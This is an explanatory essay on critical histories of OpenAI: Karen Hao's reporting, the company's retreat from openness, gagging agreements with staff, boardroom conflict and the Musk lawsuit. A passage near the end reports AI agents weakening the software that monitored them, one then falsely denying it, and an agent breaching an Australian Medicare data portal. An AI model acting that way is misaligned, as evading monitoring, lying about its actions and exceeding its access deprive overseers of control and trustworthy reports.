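# Critical histories of OpenAI as a corporate and colonial empire

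## What are these histories, and what do they say happened at OpenAI?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the program that brought text-writing AI to a mass public in November 2022. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit research laboratory with the stated aim of benefiting humanity, which earned it a good deal of admiring coverage. A smaller body of work describes a laboratory that promised openness but became secretive as it grew, and that built its products with badly paid labor and with water, power and land that other people needed. The fullest such account is *Empire of AI*, published on 20 May 2025 and written by the American journalist Karen Hao, who began reporting on OpenAI in 2019. Hao's central comparison is between today's AI companies and the colonial empires of Europe.

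### Hao's reporting, 2019 to 2025

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked at a Silicon Valley start-up before turning to journalism. She joined the magazine MIT Technology Review in 2018, and the following year OpenAI let her into its offices to write a profile. She spent three days at the company and conducted nearly three dozen interviews for the piece, which appeared on 17 February 2020. She reported a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private, as the technology site The Next Web noted that week.

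Hao's next major work on the subject, a four-part series on "AI colonialism", had little to do with OpenAI. She introduced it in April 2022 with MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, which mentions OpenAI once, in a list of companies whose slogans she distrusts. The series covered surveillance technology in South Africa, data labeling in Venezuela, ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia who had organized against the algorithms that managed them, and a Māori couple in New Zealand who were taking back control of their community's language data. Hao took the underlying idea from scholars, above all from *The Costs of Connection* (2019), in which Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias described the mass collection of personal data as a new colonialism.

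By then Hao had moved to The Wall Street Journal, where she covered Chinese technology from Hong Kong and wrote a front-page story about Kenyan workers who had sorted toxic text for OpenAI. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, she and Charlie Warzel published an account of the crisis in The Atlantic. They traced it to a split between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared what the technology might do.

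The book joins these two lines of work. Hao told the editor Justin Hendrix, in *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), that she first wanted to write about the AI industry as a new form of empire and only later decided to tell that story through OpenAI, because readers needed a central narrative to follow. The release of ChatGPT convinced her to do this. The empire thesis therefore came before most of the inside reporting on the company, and a reader can fairly ask whether the OpenAI material supports the thesis.

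Hao based the book on a large store of correspondence and documents and "over 300 interviews with around 260 people", a figure from the book that C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes. Some summaries instead say she interviewed 300 people. More than 90 of the roughly 260 people were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and about 40 more had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI, a company that supplies data work. Hao also used company memos and Slack messages. Altman did not speak to her, and OpenAI withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters.

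That is a strong base for a history of the company's internal quarrels. The reporting from abroad is different. Andrew Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, thought Hao's claims strongest where she tied them to particular people and places: a refugee in Colombia who labels data for pennies, a worker in Nairobi, activists in Chile and Uruguay. But the projects at the center of the Chilean and Uruguayan water disputes were Google's. They count against OpenAI only if one accepts Hao's further claim that OpenAI turned AI development into a race for size and the rest of the industry followed. She makes this causal claim to Hendrix, but it needs its own evidence.

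In spring 2026, *Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle's nonfiction award for books published in 2025 (National Book Critics Circle, 2026) and, according to Hao's page for the book, the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism. Reviewers mostly praised the reporting, but readers who checked the book's figures found that Hao had overstated one Chilean data center's water use, relative to the surrounding community's, by a factor of about 1,000. She corrected the error in December 2025.

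The same month, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman that is narrower in scope and kinder in tone. The two authors drew on many of the same sources, so when they agree about events inside OpenAI, that is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of engineers and researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Backers pledged $1 billion, and the founders promised to share their research, code and patents. They did not want Google, which had bought the British laboratory DeepMind, to have sole control of the most powerful AI.

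Both laboratories wanted to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its mission, as Fortune (2024) quotes it, was to develop AGI in a way that "benefits all of humanity". The definition doesn't require consciousness or humanlike thought. It also includes no test, so two people could disagree over whether the same system outperforms humans at "most" valuable work. This would matter because OpenAI has cited the goal of AGI to justify a great deal.

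Donations turned out not to cover the cost of reaching that goal. In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company underneath the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore take out $1 billion before the cap had any effect, and critics doubted that it restrained investors much. Altman became chief executive the same year. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and it later supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models.

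OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management issued an internal "code red", because a program that answers questions directly was a threat to its search business. Microsoft invested a further $10 billion early in 2023. From this point OpenAI was a consumer company, regardless of its legal form, and the other large technology firms reorganized to compete with it.

The nonprofit's board still had the right to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned on 22 November with a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director who had dismissed him and kept a seat. Although the nonprofit was formally in charge throughout, the employees and Microsoft had reversed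 its decision in five days. An internal investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Digidai's *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal website.

OpenAI's legal structure changed again in 2025. The company had proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, and in January a coalition of California nonprofits urged the state's attorney general to investigate, fearing that charitable assets worth billions would pass into private hands. In May the company dropped that plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring, completed in October, removed the cap on investors' returns and turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, an ordinary for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the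 OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's board and took a stake of about 26 percent, while Microsoft held about 27 percent.

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion when Hao finished writing in January 2025 and, Deck reports, at more than $300 billion by September. In January, OpenAI also announced Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle.

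### How companies build a large language model

Most of Hao's argument about labor and resources depends on how these systems are made. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The function's behavior depends on numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

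Engineers begin by gathering text, including websites, books, forum posts and computer code. According to Deck's summary of Hao's account, OpenAI took as much of the internet as it could get and left the copyright disputes for later. The work of writers and the posts of ordinary users enter the product at this stage, usually without their consent.

Training starts with the parameters set to random numbers. A program feeds the model text, compares its prediction for each token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions of tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations.

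No single computer could finish that in a useful time, so thousands of specialized chips share the work for weeks or months, in buildings that can now cover as much ground as a university campus. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and many data centers cool them by evaporating water. The disputes over power, water and land arise from these demands.

After this process, a model continues text the way the internet would, including the abuse. People have to do more work on it before a company can sell it. Data workers write examples of good answers, which engineers use for further training. They also rank several answers to the same question, and engineers train a separate model to predict those rankings and use its scores to adjust the main one. Other workers read violent, hateful or sexual text and sort it into categories so that engineers can build filters to detect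 it. OpenAI bought this sorting work in Kenya from 2021 through an outsourcing firm called Sama. The head of Appen, another supplier of data work, explained the demand to Hao by saying that the inputs are everything humanity has written, "so you need to control the outputs."

The consumption continues after training ends. Chips must run the model again for every token of every answer, so a popular product keeps data centers busy for as long as people use it.

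Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, more data and more computing power. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers measured how each of these affected prediction error, and found that the error fell along smooth curves, now called scaling laws. For computing power *C* and error *L*, the relation was roughly *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05). By this formula, ten times the computing power lowers the error by about 11 percent, and lowering it by another 11 percent takes ten times as much again. This is a much smaller improvement than Deck suggests in describing it as proportional to the inputs.

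Progress along that curve requires enormous and growing quantities of every input. But because the curve is smooth, a company can estimate in advance what a larger model will achieve, which makes it possible to ask investors for the money. Altman summarized the strategy in 2024 by saying that deep learning "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it". *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* cites a report that GPT-4, from 2023, was by one measure more than fifteen thousand times larger than GPT-1, from 2018. The scaling laws do not show whether other methods would have done as well with the same money and talent, and nobody tested this.

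### The claims at issue

Hao's work contains many accusations, some of them about Altman's character. Five larger claims carry the argument.

1. OpenAI abandoned the openness it had promised. The strong form of the claim concerns motive as well as conduct: the company stopped publishing its methods to protect a commercial lead, and gave safety as the reason.

2. The industry depends on people whom it pays very little and exposes to harm. Hao writes in the prologue of working conditions in Colombia and Kenya that "resembled indentured servitude". Wages, contracts and the workers' own testimony can bear on this directly, though they have to show what OpenAI knew and decided, since contractors employed the workers.

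3. Data centers take water, power and land from communities that have little say and get little back. Here the argument turns on quantities, and on comparing them with what else in the same place uses the same water or electricity.

4. Talk of safety and of AGI served to justify growth. Hao calls AGI "largely rhetorical", an excuse for seeking more wealth and power. Many people at OpenAI sincerely feared the technology, by her own account, so the claim has to explain how real fear could produce the same behavior as ambition.

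5. Building at this scale was a choice. Nothing about it was inevitable, in Hao's view; it came out of "thousands of subjective choices" by a few powerful people, and smaller models built for particular tasks could deliver much of what society needs. If that is wrong, and only very large models could have produced the benefits, then the harms in the second and third claims look less like plunder and more like a price, though it would still matter who pays it.

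## What did the 2020 investigation report, and has later evidence borne it out?

The charge that OpenAI abandoned its promised openness goes back to Hao's first long article about the company, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020). In February 2020 OpenAI had a little over 120 employees and no product that ordinary people used. The article opened by reporting that employees voted each year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them thought it likely within 15 years. Few outsiders could check Hao's account at the time, but leaks, a lawsuit and the company's own disclosures have since made that much easier.

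### How Hao reported the profile

Hao spent three days at OpenAI's San Francisco office, starting on 7 August 2019, about two weeks after the company announced its first billion dollars from Microsoft. OpenAI arranged and monitored her interviews there. She also spoke to people on her own and obtained some internal documents. She conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. Many of the employees, current and former, insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation.

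The sourcing is respectable for a magazine profile, but weaker than the number of interviews suggests. That number includes outsiders, so a reader can't tell how many insiders shared the critical view or what grudges they held. The best evidence comes from the documents and the meetings Hao attended.

In a later interview, which the blog Prophecy Update (2026) reposted, Hao said she had grown cynical about start-ups that posed as noble causes but had thought of OpenAI as an exception. Her doubts came "right off the bat", she said. Some readers suspected that she had arrived with the story already written. Her account makes that less likely, but it also means she formed her view early.

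### What she found

The "misalignment" that Hao reported was mainly about openness. OpenAI presented itself as transparent and collaborative, but insiders described a place "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees".

The most concrete example of secrecy was a project OpenAI had not made public. Hao's sources said a small team would use enormous computing power to train an AI system on images, text and other data, and that the leadership considered this the most promising route to AGI. OpenAI kept its interns out of the company meeting where it announced the project. Her sources seem to have been well informed. Eleven months after the profile appeared, OpenAI presented DALL·E and CLIP, two models trained on images paired with text, although nobody has shown that they came from the same project. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the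 profile in an AI newsletter, adds that OpenAI required employees to sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press.

Hao quoted an internal strategy document that advised staff to treat other machine-learning researchers as an audience for OpenAI's communications and to antagonize them only on purpose. The stated reason was that OpenAI wanted to influence government policy and needed a reputation as the most trusted source on the subject to do so.

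Loyalty centered on the charter. OpenAI tied pay to how well employees absorbed it. At the third level of the pay scale, they had to understand and internalize the document, and at the seventh they had to improve it and hold colleagues to it. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture", a comparison The Next Web repeated in its coverage. An outsider may find this cultish, but a more charitable reading is that a laboratory worried about drifting toward commercial goals tried to give employees a financial reason to resist.

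OpenAI's need for money is a theme throughout Hao's account. In 2017 the leadership had studied the field's most demanding training runs and found that the computing power behind them was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11-fold a year. OpenAI created the capped-profit company to pay for this, which made some employees uneasy. The leadership circulated a list of questions and answers that included whether employees could trust OpenAI, and the answer to that question began with "Yes". Hao concluded that competition and the constant need for funds had eroded the founding ideals. Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* reproduced that passage at length, and it became the best-known part of the article.

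Hao also reported that most of OpenAI's breakthroughs came from applying far more computing power to techniques that other laboratories had invented. The staff were not diverse, and a spokesperson said that a quarter of them were women or nonbinary. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* focused on Brockman's remarks about ethics. He doubted that a company could succeed if it tried "to bake in everything you might possibly need" from the beginning. Inverse took this as proof that he saw ethics as something to add on top, but he might equally have meant that nobody can anticipate every need.

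Confidential projects and nervous press officers are unsurprising at an ordinary technology company, but they matter at OpenAI because it had promised openness. That promise was looser than people remember. In its 2015 founding announcement, quoted by Contrary Research, OpenAI "strongly encouraged" its researchers to publish and spoke of eventually sharing "most—if not all" of its research. In its April 2018 charter, it warned that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Jack Clark, who worked on OpenAI's policy and communications, appended the charter to his written testimony to the US Congress that month, as he told the committee he would (Clark 2018). OpenAI had therefore publicly revised its promise by the time of Hao's visit, though the charter did not give competition as a reason for publishing less.

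### The handling of GPT-2

The profile's main example of the quarrel over openness was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, about ten times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. The company published a paper and a small version but withheld the full one because people might use it to mass-produce false news, spam or abuse. Many researchers thought this absurd. Britt Paris, a professor at Rutgers, told Hao that OpenAI seemed to be exploiting panic about AI.

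OpenAI then turned the refusal into a procedure it called staged release. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and it released the smallest (124 million parameters) in February, the next (355 million) in May, the third (774 million) in August and the full model on 5 November. Between releases, the company looked for misuse and let four universities study the larger models. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could still change its plan for releasing the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's technical report, presents the intervals as time to weigh the risks and benefits of progressively larger models.

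Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found text generated by the models, and the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without its help. Two recent Brown University graduates had already built a copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

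The absence of misuse doesn't show whether the caution was needed, since the result would be the same if the model was harmless or if the delay had worked. Employees told Hao that even if they had overdone it this time, they were setting a precedent for more dangerous research. Clark made the same argument to MIT Technology Review in August 2019, saying that AI researchers needed historical examples of handling high-stakes work and would have to create them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had adopted staged release for one of its own models, told the magazine that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

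His objection to the publicity was the better one, and Hao had seen some of that publicity being prepared when she sat in on a meeting where the policy team edited its six-month report on GPT-2. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, recommended opening a section by saying that OpenAI had done something ambitious, that others were now replicating it, and that there were reasons to think it was beneficial. He called this "part of the success-story framing". Organizations often write about themselves this way, but it shows that the people running a safety experiment were also managing its reputation.

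In March 2025 OpenAI attributed its treatment of GPT-2 to an outdated view that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap and that existing systems deserved outsized caution. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had by then left the company, accused it of rewriting its history. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of this depended on expecting a leap. Fortune also noted that the company's new statement left out the term "staged deployment". OpenAI was now playing down restraint that its critics had once mocked as theater. GPT-2 was always a weak example of secrecy, because anyone could download the whole model after nine months, and OpenAI has not allowed that with any of its flagship language models since.

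### How outsiders received the profile

Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, responded on the day of publication that the company should be more open. He said he had very limited insight into it and that his confidence in Dario Amodei, its research director, "for safety is not high". He also said government should regulate every organization developing advanced AI, including Tesla. His comments brought the article to people well beyond its usual readership, although he had no inside knowledge of the period Hao described.

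People who worried about catastrophic risk from AI were divided over the profile. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that several OpenAI employees sympathized with. On the movement's main discussion site, the thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* began with the opinion of Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association for AI research who had criticized OpenAI in the past. He thought the profile had the tone of a hit piece "without an actual hit", meaning that it revealed nothing that justified the accusation. One commenter suggested not trusting Hao in future. Another replied that singling out a journalist for standard journalistic practice was unfair and could look like an attack.

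Other readers in the same thread granted her two main points. One argued that the name OpenAI will lead people to expect openness, and that most of them will never hear that the charter changed. The same commenter agreed that the company exaggerated, noting that when OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment, it promised a computing platform that "will scale to AGI", with no "we hope" or "attempt". The profile's critics did not answer this example. A third reader pointed out that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and self-driving car makers.

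Kambhampati had a point about the evidence available in 2020, though stronger evidence came later. Hao had documented OpenAI's atmosphere, a secret project and some image management, but she had not caught the company in a serious lie or shown that its secrecy had hurt anyone. Calling the company "obsessed" was an interpretation.

That evidence concerns several kinds of secrecy. Some people who accuse OpenAI of secrecy mean that it no longer publishes its research. Others mean that it conceals its leaders' behavior from the public, the staff or its own board. Still others want to know what happens when a system or a security measure fails. Treating these as one complaint makes the argument impossible to settle, because a person can consistently want OpenAI to guard its training methods and to let former employees criticize the company.

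### What OpenAI stopped publishing

The withdrawal of research results is easy to trace in what the company disclosed about its language models.

| Model | Year | Did OpenAI give the size? | Did it describe the training data? | Could outsiders download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Yes, 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | Yes, after nine months |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Yes, 175 billion | Yes, by source and share | No |
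| GPT-4 | 2023 | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | Yes, 117 billion | In general terms | Yes |

OpenAI broke with its earlier practice of open publication in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Its technical report of about a hundred pages contained test scores and a long discussion of risks, but nothing about the model's size, hardware, data or training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been flat wrong to favor open publication. In a 2016 email to the other founders, he had already suggested that the company would share less as AGI came closer.

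The 2020 profile understated how secretive OpenAI would become about its research results. It described a laboratory that was quiet about unfinished work, but within about three years OpenAI was withholding basic facts about finished work. Sutskever's remark supports the stronger charge that the company stopped publishing to protect a commercial lead. It gives less support to the idea that OpenAI used safety as a pretext, because he openly told a reporter which reason mattered more.

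There is still a serious safety case for withholding models. A company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, and anyone with modest skill can train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Publishing methods also helps competitors catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a closer race would leave the leading developer less room to pause for safety work. Some effective altruists had considered OpenAI's original openness dangerous and were relieved when it held models back, a change Hao reported as part of a betrayal of its ideals.

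The strength of this argument depends on what a company withholds. It is strong for the parameters of a powerful model and for methods that would let a hostile government build one. It is much weaker for a list of the books and websites in the training data, which would do little for a terrorist. Such a list would help a novelist find out whether OpenAI had used her work, or a scientist work out whether a model had been trained on the questions in a test. It would also help competitors and copyright lawyers. In IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, Hao and her interviewer concentrate on the loss to scientists, who can't reproduce a result when they don't know what data went into it.

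OpenAI was not unusually closed by the standards of its industry. In October 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford scored ten developers on a hundred yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed. OpenAI got 48 points, behind Meta with 54 but ahead of Google with 40 and Anthropic with 36. By then the whole industry was fairly secretive, and the companies most associated with safety were no more open. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI led the others into secrecy, though Google's report on its next large model, published two months after GPT-4's release, omitted the model's size.

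OpenAI later returned partway to open release. In January 2025, after the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a strong model for anyone to download, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open release. In August it published gpt-oss in two sizes, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers simulated an attacker by retraining the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a model OpenAI already sold. This test was more rigorous than any it did with GPT-2. The timing suggests that competition, OpenAI's first reason for closing its models, was also a reason for releasing these.

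Secrecy inside the company has eased little. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, described a workplace where people could not discuss their projects in any detail with outsiders, and where separate Slack workspaces with layered permissions restricted access to information, according to Gizmodo. Security staff have also used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to employees' Slack messages, emails and documents, to catch leakers. The program compares news stories with records of who had opened which files, as Palazzolo, in *Source*, reported for The Information. A company with valuable secrets has reason to look for leaks, but the same tool could also be used to identify an employee who had told a journalist about misconduct.

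### How OpenAI treated its staff and its board

The most damaging evidence on corporate conduct came out in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

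Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading closely. Within days the company wrote to former employees to release them from the promise, except where it bound both sides, and several publicly confirmed receiving the message. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

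The agreements were the "hit" that Kambhampati had missed. They were written contracts with a large financial penalty for speaking. They supported Hao's 2020 report that sources feared retaliation and that OpenAI cared a great deal about loyalty, which a skeptic could have attributed to a few nervous people. They also cast doubt on the favorable public record of the preceding years, since former employees who might have complained had strong reason to keep quiet. Safety doesn't justify the agreements, because OpenAI also had employees promise not to reveal technical secrets, which would have protected the technology.

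On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter calling for a "right to warn about advanced artificial intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind; six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked companies for four commitments:

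- to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- to support a culture in which staff can criticize openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- to refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories wanted information about danger and protection for the people who provide it. They accepted that OpenAI could keep trade secrets and did not ask it to publish its models. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

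Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the safety of future systems at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. He had complained that it didn't guard its secrets carefully enough. By his account, which the blogger thezvi reviewed in *OpenAI #8*, he gave the board a memo warning of Chinese espionage after a major security incident, and the personnel department issued him an official warning for it. The company also questioned him about his team's loyalty before firing him. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking. He replied that he had shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers for comment. Thezvi concluded that OpenAI treated "anything but blind loyalty" as a threat. One man's story is not enough to establish that, but the conclusion matches what Hao's sources had told her five years earlier.

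The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 made a separate complaint, that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* concludes from the episode that the nonprofit's board "ultimately was toothless". At first the directors gave no examples, which made it easier for employees to take Altman's side. One of them, Helen Toner, gave some in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that the outside law firm which reviewed the dismissal had found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances were not the reason for it. Both accounts can be true, because directors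 may lose trust in an executive over many small evasions even if none of them is a safety scandal.

Hao's profile had described staff as loyal to OpenAI's charter. That week in 2023, nearly all of them threatened to leave after the board, whose job was to enforce the charter, dismissed Altman. The dismissal also endangered an upcoming sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so it is hard to separate their financial motives from any others.

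The largest addition to the record came in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They had obtained memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at the company, as Tech Brew reported. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Farrow and Marantz called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei had both fallen out with Altman and went on to found rival companies, so neither is a neutral witness. But Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so the later competition between the firms could not have influenced notes he took before then. His notes also cover the time of Hao's visit, when he was one of the senior people explaining the company to her. They are therefore about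 the closest thing to an independent check on her account of a laboratory that differed from its public image, and they support that account at least where Altman is concerned.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, complaining in part that the company kept GPT-4's design secret. He dropped that suit and filed another in federal court in August, arguing that he had given $38 million to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business without his knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind the for-profit structure. He also sought Altman's removal and named Microsoft as a defendant for allegedly helping.

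The trial took three weeks in Oakland, California, and ended on 18 May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours before finding that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, could keep preparing to sell shares to the public.

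The court decided only that Musk sued too late, not whether OpenAI had broken a promise to the public, so the verdict gives little support to either side. If anything, the finding counts against the charge of secrecy. A deadline of this kind normally runs from the time when a person knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. The jurors evidently thought that Musk knew or should have known years earlier, which is plausible because OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in a public blog post in March 2019.

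Several witnesses at the trial, including former colleagues and insiders, described Altman as untruthful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial*. Hao felt vindicated by the trial. She has some reason to feel that way about her reporting on the leadership's candor, since witnesses said under oath what her sources would say only anonymously. But they mostly spoke about Altman's honesty with colleagues, which was a small part of the 2020 article.

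The hearings weakened Musk's credibility as a champion of openness. He had told OpenAI in 2020 to be more open, but Brockman testified that earlier, when the founders needed money, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget of a billion dollars a year, and that the work would then have had to be secret. Lopatto (2026), who covered the hearings for The Verge, thought this testimony changed how Brockman's private journal should be read. Musk's lawyers had quoted an entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Lopatto noted that the founders were discussing whether to remove Musk from the board while he was trying to take them all to Tesla. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) had made a similar complaint in January, accusing Musk of cutting the journal, and his own 2017 remarks about a for-profit structure, to fit his case. OpenAI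 is an interested party, but it printed the longer passages beside the short ones so that readers could compare them.

### What happens when something goes wrong

Hao's profile contained almost nothing about safety incidents, because in 2019 OpenAI ran few systems that could cause one. The subject became important only after ChatGPT, and the early record was poor. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the police, because they reasoned that the thief had taken no customer data and seemed to have no link to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner wrote his memo after this break-in.

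French-Owen, the engineer who described the divided Slack workspaces, gave OpenAI more credit for its safety work than its critics do. He wrote that many people there worked on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, but that most of their work was never published, and he thought more of it should be. If he is right, secrecy about safety work made the company look worse than it was.

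In 2026 OpenAI began to disclose far more. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". Agents are programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Some of the disclosures were against the company's interest. On 20 October OpenAI described two incidents in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one had then falsely denied it, according to ABC News. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. An organization that cared only for its image, as the laboratory in the 2020 profile sometimes seemed to, would probably not have volunteered this.

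"Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", published in Information Age, reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, so outsiders could not tell what share of the total the 19 published cases represented.

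Independent access would help with that, and OpenAI took a step toward it in mid-November 2026. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments", it announced agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will examine its systems and practices from the inside. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Neither Hao in 2019 nor the signatories of the 2024 letter had comparable access, and the arrangement lets outsiders look for dangers while OpenAI keeps its research secret. The agreements were only a few weeks old by early December, and their value will depend on how broadly OpenAI defines "confidential" when an assessor finds something embarrassing.

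## What does it mean to call an AI company an empire?

Hao claims that OpenAI and its rivals behave like the colonial powers of Europe. The Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* reprints a passage from her book in which she says she has found "only one metaphor" for these companies, that of empire. She writes that empires seized resources that were not their own and exploited the people they subjugated to mine, cultivate and refine those resources. They justified this by spreading racist ideas of their own superiority, which even the conquered sometimes accepted, and they defended their quest for power by pointing to rival empires.

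In interviews Hao has reduced the comparison to four features, which she explained most fully in Masters of Scale's *How today’s AI giants mirror global empires of the past*:

1. Empires lay claim to resources that are not their own, and reinterpret the rules so that the resources seem always to have been theirs. Hao has in mind companies that copy personal data and creative work from the internet and call it fair use.
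2. They exploit labor. She includes data workers, and also everyone who will lose bargaining power if OpenAI builds the labor-replacing systems that its definition of AGI describes.
3. They monopolize the production of knowledge. AI companies have hired most of the leading researchers, and Hao asks people to imagine climate science if oil and gas companies paid most of the scientists.
4. They present themselves as the good empire, which must be strong enough to beat an evil one and bring progress to humanity. OpenAI's evil empire was at first Google and is now increasingly China.

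Hao told The Creative Process that she adopted this wording after writing the book. In the book's own summary, on page 400, she writes that OpenAI's mission attracts talent with a grand ambition, gathers capital while removing regulation and dissent, and stays vague enough for whoever is in charge to reinterpret it. That description would also fit a crusade or a space program. The four features are more specific, so they are easier to test.

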